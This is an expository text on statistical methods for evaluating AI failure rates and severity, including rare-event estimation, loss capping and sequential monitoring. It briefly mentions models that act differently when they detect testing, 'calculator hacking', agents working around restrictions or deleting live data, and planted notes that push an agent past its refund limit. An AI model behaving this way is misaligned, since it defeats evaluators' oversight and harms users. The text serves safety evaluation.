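| Clean uses | Confidence if uses are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
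|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 500,000 | Almost 100% | 34% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 0.3% |

If we include a 1% chance that all uses succeed or fail together, confidence peaks at around 50,000 clean uses and then collapses. The 75% belief allows a failure rate as high as 1 per 100,000. At that rate, a million independent uses would all be clean about once in 22,000 attempts. If the uses instead succeed or fail together, and the failure rate is just above 10 per 100,000, all million would be clean with a probability of 99.99%. As the clean record grows, it therefore favours this second explanation more and more strongly, despite its small starting probability.

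A few failures can prevent this collapse. If every use had the same outcome, the record would contain only successes or only failures, so one failure among many successes rules that out. Further use without failures can then raise confidence towards 100%, although this takes much more use than it would with a clean record of independent outcomes. A clean record can therefore support less confidence than one with some failures. Failures are evidence that the problems people are looking for can occur under these conditions and that someone would notice them, but they aren't good news about the model.

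Salako and Zhao note that a record might be misleadingly clean because the inputs were all easy or the process for detecting failures was broken. Kaur adds a reason specific to AI models. A model that detects it is being tested may adopt a single policy for the whole test, so that thousands of prompts reveal little more than one decision. Evaluators can test the review process with known failures and check that the record includes difficult uses.

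The size of the effect depends on what else the assessor believes. If the assessor's 75% belief were that the system never fails, use without failures could not undermine it, and confidence would level off at about 99%. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without failing. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7 per 100,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to about one in ten.

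Outcomes are unlikely to all succeed or fail together in a chat product with millions of unrelated users, so the worst case probably exaggerates the danger there. This is more likely in a test suite or in one customer's automated jobs. The statistical model also simplifies by assuming that each outcome depends directly only on the one before it and that the strength of this dependence never changes. Still, an evaluator who quotes a very low bound on the failure rate from a long record without failures should explain why a small doubt about independence would not invalidate it.

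### Estimating rare failures from tests

Waiting for rare failures is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate their probability from tests that produce few or none. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of the harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Even when every prompt in a test gets a safe reply, some prompts have higher elicitation probabilities than others.

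Their method measures this probability for each test prompt and extrapolates from the ten highest values to the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set. The extrapolation relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If *Q* is the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* exceeds, then −log(−log *Q*) rises in a straight line with log *n*.

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has one above 10^(−4). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore elicit the behavior about 1.7% of the time (10^(−1.78)), although the worst prompt in the test did so only about once in 10,000 attempts.

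Jones and colleagues tested this extrapolation on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a lognormal curve to all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation, which matters because an underestimate could encourage a premature release.

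Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. A smaller experiment sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Its average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the team left out substances for which the model already complied often. No forecast went beyond a thousand times the size of the test. The test prompts also always came from the same source as the later ones, a condition that new users or adaptive attackers would break.

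Measuring a small elicitation probability by brute force takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They then sample from that version and reduce the weight of each harmful answer according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it.

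Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer in 250 of 500 samples, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely from the original model. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the 500 samples contain 0.05 failures, a rate of one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably have produced no failures in 500 attempts, and the rule of three would then have given only an upper bound of 0.6%.

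Angell and colleagues applied the method to 313 harmful requests and five small open models. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% had produced at least one. These results make it hard to justify a claim that a language model's failure rate is exactly zero, which would have lifted the ceiling in the worst-case calculation.

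Rewording a request greatly changed the estimated probability of harm. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimate was about one in a million, but the most dangerous of 25 innocent paraphrases raised it to 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore almost useless for predicting harm in deployment, where people ask the same thing in many ways. An average over many prompts is more informative. Using 30% of the paraphrases, the researchers could predict fairly accurately how dangerous the worst of the other 70% would be.

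The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators usually lack, and it relies on an automated judge that can be wrong. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. They also left out requests that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 ordinary samples, so nobody has checked the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

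Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) did check estimates that small in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event, and checked their estimates against more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could calculate or measure separately. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates on GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. But the study's two models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2, are tiny by current standards, and the clearest results concern whether particular words appear.

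*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often artificial prompts trigger extremely long or repetitive replies from models that outsiders can only query. The team tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long replies, and some estimates needed only 200 queries. The probabilities depend on how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment. They can help compare two models but can't serve as a pre-deployment estimate.

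That estimate requires both the chance of failure on each prompt and the mix of prompts that people will send. Simulated deployment supplies a realistic mix but can't measure very low rates. Importance sampling can measure much lower rates, but so far it has mostly done so on fixed lists of prompts. Angell and colleagues say that using it on realistic everyday prompts would be a valuable next step. If that worked, an assessor could support a statement such as "90% confident that the rate is at most one in a million" with something better than judgement.

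## How much one severe failure should count

A failure rate counts a deleted scratch file and a deleted customer database as one failure each. To know how much harm a model does, we also need to know how severe its failures are. Severity is harder to learn from use than the failure rate, because one event can do more harm than all the others together.

### Expected harm

The expected harm of a task is the chance that it goes wrong multiplied by the average harm when it does. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use this product as a simple measure of risk, and add that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. Srivastava adds a middle step, because a safeguard may stop a failure before it harms anyone:

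expected harm = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm.

Suppose an agent tries to delete live data in one task in 10,000, a confirmation step stops 95% of the attempts, and each deletion that gets through loses 200 hours of work. The expected harm is 0.0001 × 0.05 × 200 = 0.001 hours per task, or 100 hours per 100,000 tasks. Better backups might halve the hours lost per deletion without changing the failure rate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes more generally that some precautions affect only the severity of accidents and others only their probability.

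Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that between 2023 and 2025 an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. But the worst losses seem to have grown, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A fivefold rise in average harm per incident would cancel that fall. Trout and colleagues call their data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions, and the lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk.

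### How many failures it takes to measure total harm

The older credibility rule requires 1,537 failures for 5% accuracy at 95% confidence, but that standard is for a count. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* extends it to total losses. Let *μ* and *σ* now stand for the mean and standard deviation of harm per failure. If the number of failures is Poisson with mean *N*, and the harms are independent of each other and of the count, total harm has mean *Nμ* and variance *N*(*σ*² + *μ*²). Requiring the total to fall within a fraction *r* of its mean then gives

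*N* = (*y*/*r*)² × [1 + (*σ*/*μ*)²].

The first factor is the count standard, and the second raises it when harms are unequal. If every failure did the same harm, *σ* would be zero and the standard would stay at 1,537.

A common model for very unequal losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is [*θ*/(*x* + *θ*)]^*α*. The scale *θ* doesn't affect the standard, but the shape *α* does, because (*σ*/*μ*)² equals *α*/(*α* − 2):

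| Harm per failure | Multiplier | Failures required |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1 | 1,537 |
| Pareto, shape 4 | 3 | 4,610 |
| Pareto, shape 3 | 4 | 6,150 |
| Pareto, shape 2.5 | 6 | 9,220 |
| Pareto, shape 2.1 | 22 | 33,800 |
| Pareto, shape 2 or less | Infinite | No number is enough |

When the shape parameter is 2, a large loss that is twice the size of another is about four times rarer, but its square is four times larger. Each doubling in size therefore adds about the same amount to the average squared loss, so the variance is infinite. Real harm is limited, since an agent can't delete more data than exists, but if the limit is a million times the typical loss, the standard is still useless even though it is finite.

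Severity also raises the credibility constant *k* in Bühlmann's formula, by the same multiplier if the evaluator knows the average harm and is unsure only of the failure rate. In the opening case, a Pareto shape of 3 would raise *k* from 5,000 turns to 20,000 and cut *Z* from 0.67 to 0.33. If severity has infinite variance, *Z* is zero and the formula gives the recorded harm no weight, although the count of failures is as informative as before.

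Tails this heavy do seem to occur. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) reports a power-law exponent of about 1.33 for losses from cryptocurrency incidents that an emergency intervention could have limited, with fewer than 50 incidents causing about 80% of the total. An exponent of 1.33 implies infinite variance under either usual definition. The paper's fit test has a *p*-value below 0.001, which would normally count against an exact power law, so the concentration of losses is better established than the exponent.

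For AI failures, nobody can yet calculate *σ*/*μ* from public records. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates severity on ordered scales for ten types of harm. These scales rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another, and *σ*/*μ* depends on that difference. For example, if 90 failures are minor, nine are moderate and one is severe, scoring the three levels 1, 2 and 3 gives a multiplier of 1.1, while scoring them 1, 10 and 100 gives 14. Giudici and colleagues instead measured how concentrated the ratings were. They found the most concentration in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms, which may help a regulator decide where to look first. For harms without a natural unit, Srivastava recommends estimating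 the probability that a failure reaches a stated level of severity, which doesn't require giving each level a numerical score.

### Capping each loss

When one loss dominates a record, an actuary can divide the record into primary and excess losses and give each its own credibility, as the Actuarial Standards Board notes. The primary part is the harm up to a fixed cap, and the excess is everything above it. The Board's standard gives no formula, so the invented example below applies Bühlmann's to each part.

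A coding agent has completed 50,000 tasks with ten failures, exactly as many as the tests predicted. Nine of them cost 100 hours of work between them. The tenth wiped a production database and cost 900 hours, which is 90% of all the recorded harm. Before release, the evaluator had set a cap of 50 hours and written down these expectations:

- The tests predict 20 failures per 100,000 tasks, with a CV of 1.
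- Harm up to the cap averages 12 hours per failure, with a standard deviation of 12.
- Among similar agents, one failure in 200 passes the cap, by 600 hours on average.

The predicted harm per 100,000 tasks is therefore 240 hours below the cap and 60 above it. The revision takes four steps.

1. Count the tenth failure as 50 hours. The capped total is 150 hours, or 300 per 100,000 tasks.
2. Weight the capped part. Because *σ*/*μ* is 1, *k* doubles from 5,000 tasks to 10,000. *Z* is 0.83, and the revised figure is 290 hours.
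3. Revise the rate of failures that pass the cap. The prediction was 0.1 per 100,000 tasks, and the evaluator, who doubts that the other agents are comparable, gives it a CV of 2. The record should have contained 0.05 such failures, so *Z* is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or 0.17. The observed rate is 2 per 100,000 and the revised rate is 0.42.
4. Multiply that rate by 600 hours to get an excess of 250 hours. The total is 540 hours per 100,000 tasks.

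The benefit is clearest from what each method would have estimated if the database had survived and the agent had failed only nine times:

| Method | Without the tenth failure | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded harm alone | 200 | 2,000 |
| Uncapped, with the weight for a count (*Z* = 0.91) | 209 | 1,845 |
| Uncapped, allowing for unequal harms (*Z* = 0.35) | 265 | 894 |
| Capped, with the excess left at its predicted 60 hours | 267 | 350 |
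| Capped, with the excess revised | 257 | 540 |

The third row assumes that the amounts above the cap have a standard deviation equal to their mean. With a heavier tail, that row's *Z* would fall towards zero, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing even from the nine ordinary failures. Splitting the losses avoids this by giving the ordinary harm its own weight of 0.83, separate from the weight of 0.17 for the rate of very large failures.

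The evaluator still has to choose the cap, and should choose it before seeing the record. A lower cap makes the estimate of capped harm steadier, but it leaves more of the harm above the cap, where there is the least evidence.

### Does capping discard the important event?

A safety team could fairly object that the wiped database is exactly the event testing was supposed to prevent, and that the cap discards 850 of its 900 hours. The objection succeeds against the fourth row of the table, where the evaluator takes the excess from other agents' records and never revises it. That evaluator would report 350 hours whether the tenth failure accounted for 60 hours or 60,000.

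In step 3, the single event raised the estimated rate of very large failures about fourfold. With a gamma prior and a short record, one event multiplies the expected rate by roughly 1 + CV², where CV is the prior's standard deviation divided by its mean. That is a factor of two for a CV of 1, five for a CV of 2 and ten for a CV of 3. How far one severe failure should move the estimate depends mostly on how sure the evaluator was that such failures were rare. A team that had good grounds for its low estimate can reasonably double it, but a team that had merely assumed severe failures were rare should raise its estimate much more.

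The average size of the excess may also need revising. The excess in this failure was 850 hours, against the expected 600, and using 850 would raise the total from 540 to 644. But one failure is poor evidence about the average of a heavy-tailed quantity, so the estimate should probably still rest mostly on the wider data.

An average isn't enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because an expected loss of 540 hours could come from many small nuisances or an occasional ruined business. For this reason, Srivastava keeps expected loss separate from stressed and tail loss, and classes a consequence as high if it is severe or irreversible, even when a safeguard makes it unlikely. A severe failure may also show that the test never covered the dangerous use, in which case the evaluator shouldn't use an average at all.

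### When minor failures give warning of severe ones

Step 3 used only one event. Minor failures are much more common, and if they predict severe ones, the evaluator can use them to estimate the rate of severe failures before any has happened.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models several firms that rely on the same software service. Each incident caused by an AI agent has the same probability, *s*, of disrupting that service for everyone. If incidents are independent and follow a Poisson process, disruptions also follow a Poisson process, at *s* times the incident rate. Halving the incident rate would therefore halve the disruption rate. If *s* is one in 1,000, for example, 500 incidents bring a 39% chance of at least one disruption.

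That conclusion fails if minor and severe failures have different causes. Suppose an agent has 1,000 minor failures per million tasks. Of these, 990 are typing slips that never do serious damage, and in the other ten the agent works around a restriction. There is one severe failure for every 20 workarounds, or 0.5 per million tasks. The developer then removes 90% of the slips. Minor failures fall to 109 per million, and an evaluator who scales severe failures in proportion would report a rate of about 0.05, although the true rate is still 0.5. If the workarounds had doubled instead, minor failures would have risen by only 1% while severe failures doubled.

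Data from self-driving cars present the same problem. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Cruise's disengagement rate per mile fell by about 7% a month. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe, unless an explicit severity model connects them. They didn't test whether disengagements predict collisions, and there is good reason to doubt it, because a disengagement usually depends on a person deciding to take over, so dangerous driving that nobody interrupts isn't counted. A company that told its drivers to take over sooner would record more disengagements and might have fewer collisions. Adding three collisions to the 479 disengagements would produce a large count with a high credibility weight, but nearly all of the evidence would be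 about takeovers.

Near misses, in which only a safeguard or luck prevented serious harm, are usually better precursors because they share most of the severe failure's causes. For example, the agent that tries to delete live data has made 30 attempts in 300,000 tasks, and the confirmation step has stopped them all. Because no deletion has occurred, the record of deletions alone gives only an upper bound of one per 100,000 tasks. If testers send 200 known dangerous commands to the confirmation step and it misses ten, or 5%, the estimated rate of deletions is 0.5 per 100,000 tasks. Srivastava asks for safeguards to be tested this way, on the assumption that the model has already failed.

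The 30 attempts are enough to estimate the rate of attempts to within about 18%, so the largest remaining uncertainty is how often the safeguard fails. The testers' commands may be easier to stop than the agent's. A monitor may also share the agent's blind spots. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, and advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless there is reason to think the components fail independently. If the confirmation step relies on the same model as the agent, the 5% failure rate could be far too low for the commands that matter.

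### Putting a price on failures without past claims

The expected loss from severe failures is their rate multiplied by the average loss per failure. Insurers of AI agents need loss amounts now but have almost no past claims to take them from. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) builds them from fixed rules and scenarios. It scores each action an agent takes on how far its effects could spread, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the task and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. It then multiplies the result by a score for irreversibility, so reading a file scores zero and permanently deleting one keeps its full score. The amounts also depend on the customer, with assumed assets at stake averaging $2,000 for a customer with read-only uses and $250,000 for one running financial operations.

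Xu and colleagues assumed that losses follow lognormal distributions, with averages of about $501,000 for a financial claim, $24,300 for a coding claim and $4,100 for a document claim. Given the spreads they assumed, the formula for total harm implies that an insurer would need about 4,200 coding claims or 14,600 financial claims to rely on its own record.

To check the scale, they collected 31 public losses from related fields. These range from $812, which an airline paid after its chatbot misstated a fare policy, to a projected $2.3 billion from a cyberattack on the payments company Change Healthcare. Experts also reviewed the rules' labels for 300 real coding sessions and accepted 295 unchanged.

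Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the public losses aren't claims against AI agents and can't show how often such claims will occur, and that the expert review supports the labels but not the dollar amounts. They therefore offer the results as evidence about which pricing and control policies work better than others, not as final insurance rates. The tail they assume is especially doubtful. They use the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in 2012 as an anchor for the extreme end of financial losses, yet under their distribution a loss that large would occur about once in 17 million financial claims.

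Their simulations also suggest how costly it could be to neglect rare, extreme losses. With a modest allowance for these losses, premiums covered claims and costs in only 24% of simulated portfolios, and a larger allowance raised this to 80%. Better estimates of the failure rate did not make up for leaving the allowance out. Similarly, an evaluator who has estimated an AI model's failure rate to within a few percent could still underestimate the harm from rare, severe failures.

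Trout and colleagues would estimate severity from incident data where it exists, and otherwise from the cost of similar accidents without AI. A leak of customer records by an AI system, for example, probably costs about as much as any other leak of the same records. Public incident databases rarely give costs, so Trout and colleagues expect insurers to depend on private ones. To estimate how severe a failure could be at worst, they propose red teaming. This is useful, but the worst result testers reach is only a minimum for the worst possible result, because a more skilled attacker or an unforeseen accident could exceed it.

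A limit that the model can't override gives firmer evidence. Srivastava's example is a server that rejects any refund above a set amount, whatever the model requests. If testers confirm that the check works, no single refund can exceed the limit, so the design guarantees that the harm per refund has finite variance. The developer also has to limit the number of refunds, because the agent may still be able to cause a ruinous loss by making 10,000 small ones.

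## When field evidence should reopen an evaluation

The credibility formula always gives the tests some weight, however far the observed failure rate is from the predicted one. Sometimes the evaluator should instead conclude that the test never measured the failure rate in use, stop averaging, and evaluate the model again. Here, a trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires the evaluator to do this.

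### Revising a rate or rejecting a test

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss scientific reports that give a catastrophe a tiny probability. Such a figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, the probability a reader needs is

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

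In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. That makes the total chance of catastrophe just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe then happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. The assumed chance of a flaw is at the low end of an estimate Ord and colleagues cite, that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do.

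Now suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that a safety test was valid, in which case the model fails once per million uses. If the test was invalid, the model fails 100 times per million. The average over both possibilities is about 6 per million, and Bühlmann's formula gives a *k* of about 12,800 uses. The table compares its revised rate with a full Bayesian calculation:

| Field record | Chance that the test was invalid | Rate per 100,000, full Bayes | Rate per 100,000, linear formula |
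|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 10,000 uses | 1.9% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| One failure in 10,000 | 66% | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Three failures in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| One failure in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.10 | 0.95 |

A failure is 100 times more likely if the test was invalid, so each one multiplies the odds of invalidity by 100. Every 10,000 uses without a failure divide those odds by about 2.7. One failure in 10,000 uses therefore turns odds of 1 to 19 into about 2 to 1. The linear formula can't match this jump because it adds the same amount for every failure. Its estimate rises too little after the first failure, and by the third it has passed 10 per 100,000, the highest rate the evaluator considered possible.

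With one failure in 100,000 uses, the linear formula errs in the other direction. If the test were invalid, there would have been about ten failures by then, and seeing only one would be very unlikely. The record therefore supports the test, and the failure was probably bad luck. But the formula gives 89% of the weight to the observed rate of 1 per 100,000, which is ten times the rate expected if the test is valid.

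The figure of 0.10 depends on allowing only two possible rates. If the evaluator moves 5% of the probability from the valid test to a third possibility, a rate of 10 per million, the same record gives 0.27. A real evaluator should allow for small errors as well as large ones, which makes the two methods disagree less.

The loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* was enough on its own to reject NASA managers' estimate of the shuttle's risk in favour of the engineers' estimate. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 0.025% at the managers' rate and about 22% at the engineers' rate.

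Statisticians call this kind of contradiction a prior-data conflict. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) notes that convenient priors, including the gamma prior behind the credibility formula, are insensitive to it. Suppose the opening case had produced 50 failures in 10,000 turns, where the tests implied two. With a CV of 1, the revised rate would be 340 per 100,000, with a 95% range of about 250 to 440. That range excludes the observed rate of 500, but the output includes no warning, so the evaluator has to check separately whether the prediction and the record are unlikely to both be right.

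### A failure the test could not have produced

Both the number of failures and their causes are evidence. Suppose an agent completes a million simulated tasks without deleting a customer's files, so the rule of three puts the rate of deletions below 3 per million. In its first 10,000 real tasks, the agent fails 21 times, compared with 20 predicted, and one of the failures is a deletion. An investigation finds that the agent lost track of which files were its own after working for three days, whereas every simulated task ended within an hour.

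The overall failure rate has barely changed, but the million simulated tasks turn out to contain no evidence about deletions of this kind, so only the real tasks are relevant. One deletion in 10,000 real tasks gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 560 per million, which raises the upper bound nearly 200-fold. The evaluator should reopen the evaluation for long tasks, even though a sensible alarm based on the total failure count would not have gone off.

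Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was a milder case. Williams and colleagues traced the error to their simulated environment, so forecasts for other behaviour that depends on the same tools were also in doubt. Raising only the estimate for calculator hacking would have left those forecasts unchanged. A model that recognises tests could distort the forecasts for every category at once.

One objection is that anyone can explain a failure this way afterwards. Every real failure involves a particular user, file and date that the test lacked, so a critic can always say that the test could not have produced it. A developer can misuse the same reasoning by calling each embarrassing failure a special case that the test was never meant to cover.

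It is best to settle before release which failures would reopen an evaluation. The evaluator can list the conditions that the test covered, such as the longest session, the available tools, the permissions and the languages. A failure that depends on a condition outside the list then triggers a new evaluation. Staff can check whether it does by rerunning the task with and without that condition. If the failure recurs in ten of 100 three-day runs and in none of 100 one-hour runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction less than once in 1,000 times. The list won't anticipate every cause, but staff can compare a failure against it instead of arguing about what the test was meant to cover.

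A single event can refute a categorical claim, such as the claim that a retrieved note cannot override an agent's refund policy. Srivastava distinguishes such claims from claims about rates. In the invented refund example, three of 20 planted notes lead the agent to attempt a refund above its limit. This refutes the claim outright, and there is no rate to revise. For a claim about a rate, the evaluator must set the highest tolerable rate before testing.

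Engineers of self-driving vehicles use a similar tool, the safety performance indicator. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires these indicators. Each is a measurement with a threshold, linked to one claim in the safety case (the structured argument that the product is safe enough). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false. The engineers must then find the root cause and fix the argument, the vehicle or the way people operate it.

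A claim can still be false while its indicator stays within limits. Ratiu and colleagues list the broader objection that no set of indicators could be sufficient in an open world. Their partial remedy is to monitor the indicators themselves. If an accident happens and no lower-level indicator gave warning, the set was inadequate and needs additions. An AI developer could apply the same rule to serious incidents that none of its triggers caught. The scheme is early work, and the paper reports no trial of it.

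### How many failures are too many?

Even when the causes of failures are unclear, or nobody has had time to investigate them, an evaluator can set a number of failures that reopens the evaluation. This threshold is the smallest number that would be reached less than, say, 5% of the time if the test's prediction were correct.

In the opening case, the tests predicted two failures in 10,000 turns. If that rate is correct, the chance of five or more failures is 5.3%, and the chance of six or more is 1.7%. The 5% alarm therefore goes off at six failures, one more than were observed.

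But the evaluator never believed that the prediction was exact. With a CV of 1, part of any surprise is the ordinary inaccuracy of tests, which the revised estimate already allows for. The alarm should then use the counts to be expected once this uncertainty is included. For a gamma prior with a CV of 1 and *m* expected failures, the chance of at least *c* failures is

[*m*/(*m* + 1)]^*c*.

With *m* = 2, the chance of seven or more failures is 5.9% and the chance of eight or more is 3.9%, so the alarm goes off at eight.

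An alarm set at six failures signals that the model may be failing more often than predicted, while one set at eight signals that the test may have missed by more than such tests usually do. Eight is the better threshold for reopening an evaluation, because the credibility formula can handle ordinary misses. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) takes a related approach, comparing how far the data moved the evaluator's beliefs with how far the prior predicted they would move. The five failures doubled the estimated rate, from 20 to 40 per 100,000, but under the prior there was a 13% chance of an upward revision at least that large.

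The higher threshold misses more real problems:

| True rate, relative to the prediction | Chance of an alarm at six | Chance of an alarm at eight |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Three times | 55% | 26% |
| Five times | 93% | 78% |

More use improves the alarm that treats the prediction as exact more than the one that includes a CV of 1. With 20 failures expected, the first goes off at 29, about one and a half times the prediction. The second goes off at 62, and further use would never bring its threshold below about three times the prediction. An evaluator who wants a stricter limit has to show that the tests justify a smaller CV. With a CV of 0.5, the limit is about 1.9 times the prediction.

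For rare failures, the threshold can be very low. The forecast for calculator hacking implied 0.17 cases in 10,000 turns, and with a CV of 1, two cases would trigger an alarm. At the rate Williams and colleagues later measured, 10,000 graded turns would have had about an 87% chance of containing at least two cases, so a developer who checked that many would probably have had reason to doubt the forecast.

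It also helps to decide beforehand which estimate to use while the evaluation is reopened. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes preparing a sequence of alternative priors before seeing any data, then moving through the sequence only until the conflict disappears. In the opening case, eight failures would conflict with a CV of 1. With a CV of 2, the chance of eight or more is about 8%, which is no longer a conflict at the 5% level, and the revised rate is 73 per 100,000 instead of 60. The developer can use 73 per 100,000 until the new tests are ready.

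### Checking the record as it grows

A count alarm applies to a fixed amount of use, but developers look at their records every week. If each week has its own count and its own 5% alarm, a model that performs exactly as predicted has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Waiting until the end of the year would solve that problem, but it would leave a bad model in use until then.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test for data that arrive gradually. The evaluator chooses an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, then keeps a running score of how strongly the data support one over the other. For example, the evaluator might choose rates of 1 and 3 per 100,000, with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

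1. The score starts at zero. It is the logarithm of how much likelier the record is at the higher rate.
2. Each failure is three times likelier at the higher rate, so it adds log 3, or 1.10.
3. Each use subtracts 0.00002, the difference between the two rates.
4. If the score reaches log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, the test condemns the model. If it falls to −2.94, the test clears it. Otherwise the evaluator keeps watching.

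Without any failures, the score reaches −2.94 after about 147,000 uses. Three failures add 3.30, enough to condemn the model if they all occur within the first 17,600 uses. Later failures need more company:

| Failures so far | Condemned if they occur within | Cleared if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not possible | 147,000 uses |
| 1 | Not possible | 202,000 |
| 2 | Not possible | 257,000 |
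| 3 | 17,600 uses | 312,000 |
| 4 | 72,500 | 367,000 |
| 5 | 127,000 | 422,000 |

A fixed-sample test needs about 524,000 uses. Wald's test, with the same error rates, needs roughly 200,000 to 300,000 on average when the true rate is one of the two rates it compares, and it ends much sooner when a model is very bad.

Several recent papers apply such tests to AI. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's method to check whether an update has made an agent worse, and gives a cost of $0.01 to $1.00 per trial. At those prices, the 147,000 clean trials in this example would cost between about $1,500 and $147,000. This is one reason to run the test on real use, where only review adds to the cost.

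*agent-risk* (2026) includes a version of its test for harm observed in real use after someone changes an agent. This version limits the chance of certifying an unsafe agent, provided that the agent's chance of harm in every episode is at least the unacceptable level, whatever happened in earlier episodes. Predicting how quickly the test will certify a safe agent requires full independence between episodes, but this limit does not. The guarantee still doesn't cover episodes that succeed or fail together.

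A long run of clean uses also makes Wald's score slower to detect a later decline. After 140,000 clean uses the score is −2.8, so if the model suddenly gets worse, it takes at least six failures instead of three to judge it unsafe. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) deals with this by spreading the evidence over many dates when the decline might have begun. Its basic test raises an alarm once the likelihood ratio reaches 1/*α*, or 20 for a 5% error rate, and the limit on false alarms holds however often the auditor checks.

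### Lessons from vaccine surveillance

The choice of the unacceptable rate affects which true rates the test above will clear. A true rate of 1.5 per 100,000 is 50% above the acceptable one, yet the test will usually clear it, because the score falls on average whenever the true rate is below about 1.8. "Cleared" means that the record fits a rate of 1 much better than a rate of 3.

Investigators in the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccinations to the health records of more than nine million people, met this problem. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes how they applied Wald's test each week to a new childhood vaccine, testing for both a 20% increase in risk and a doubling. On the same data, the test raised an alarm for one of these increases and cleared the vaccine for the other. The statistician Martin Kulldorff then developed a version, called MaxSPRT,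 that estimates the size of the increase from the data, so the user specifies only the false-alarm rate and how long surveillance will last.

This seems the better default for an AI developer who has no particular bad rate in mind. Wald's original version is useful when a safety case specifies a maximum tolerable rate, because that rate can serve as the alternative hypothesis.

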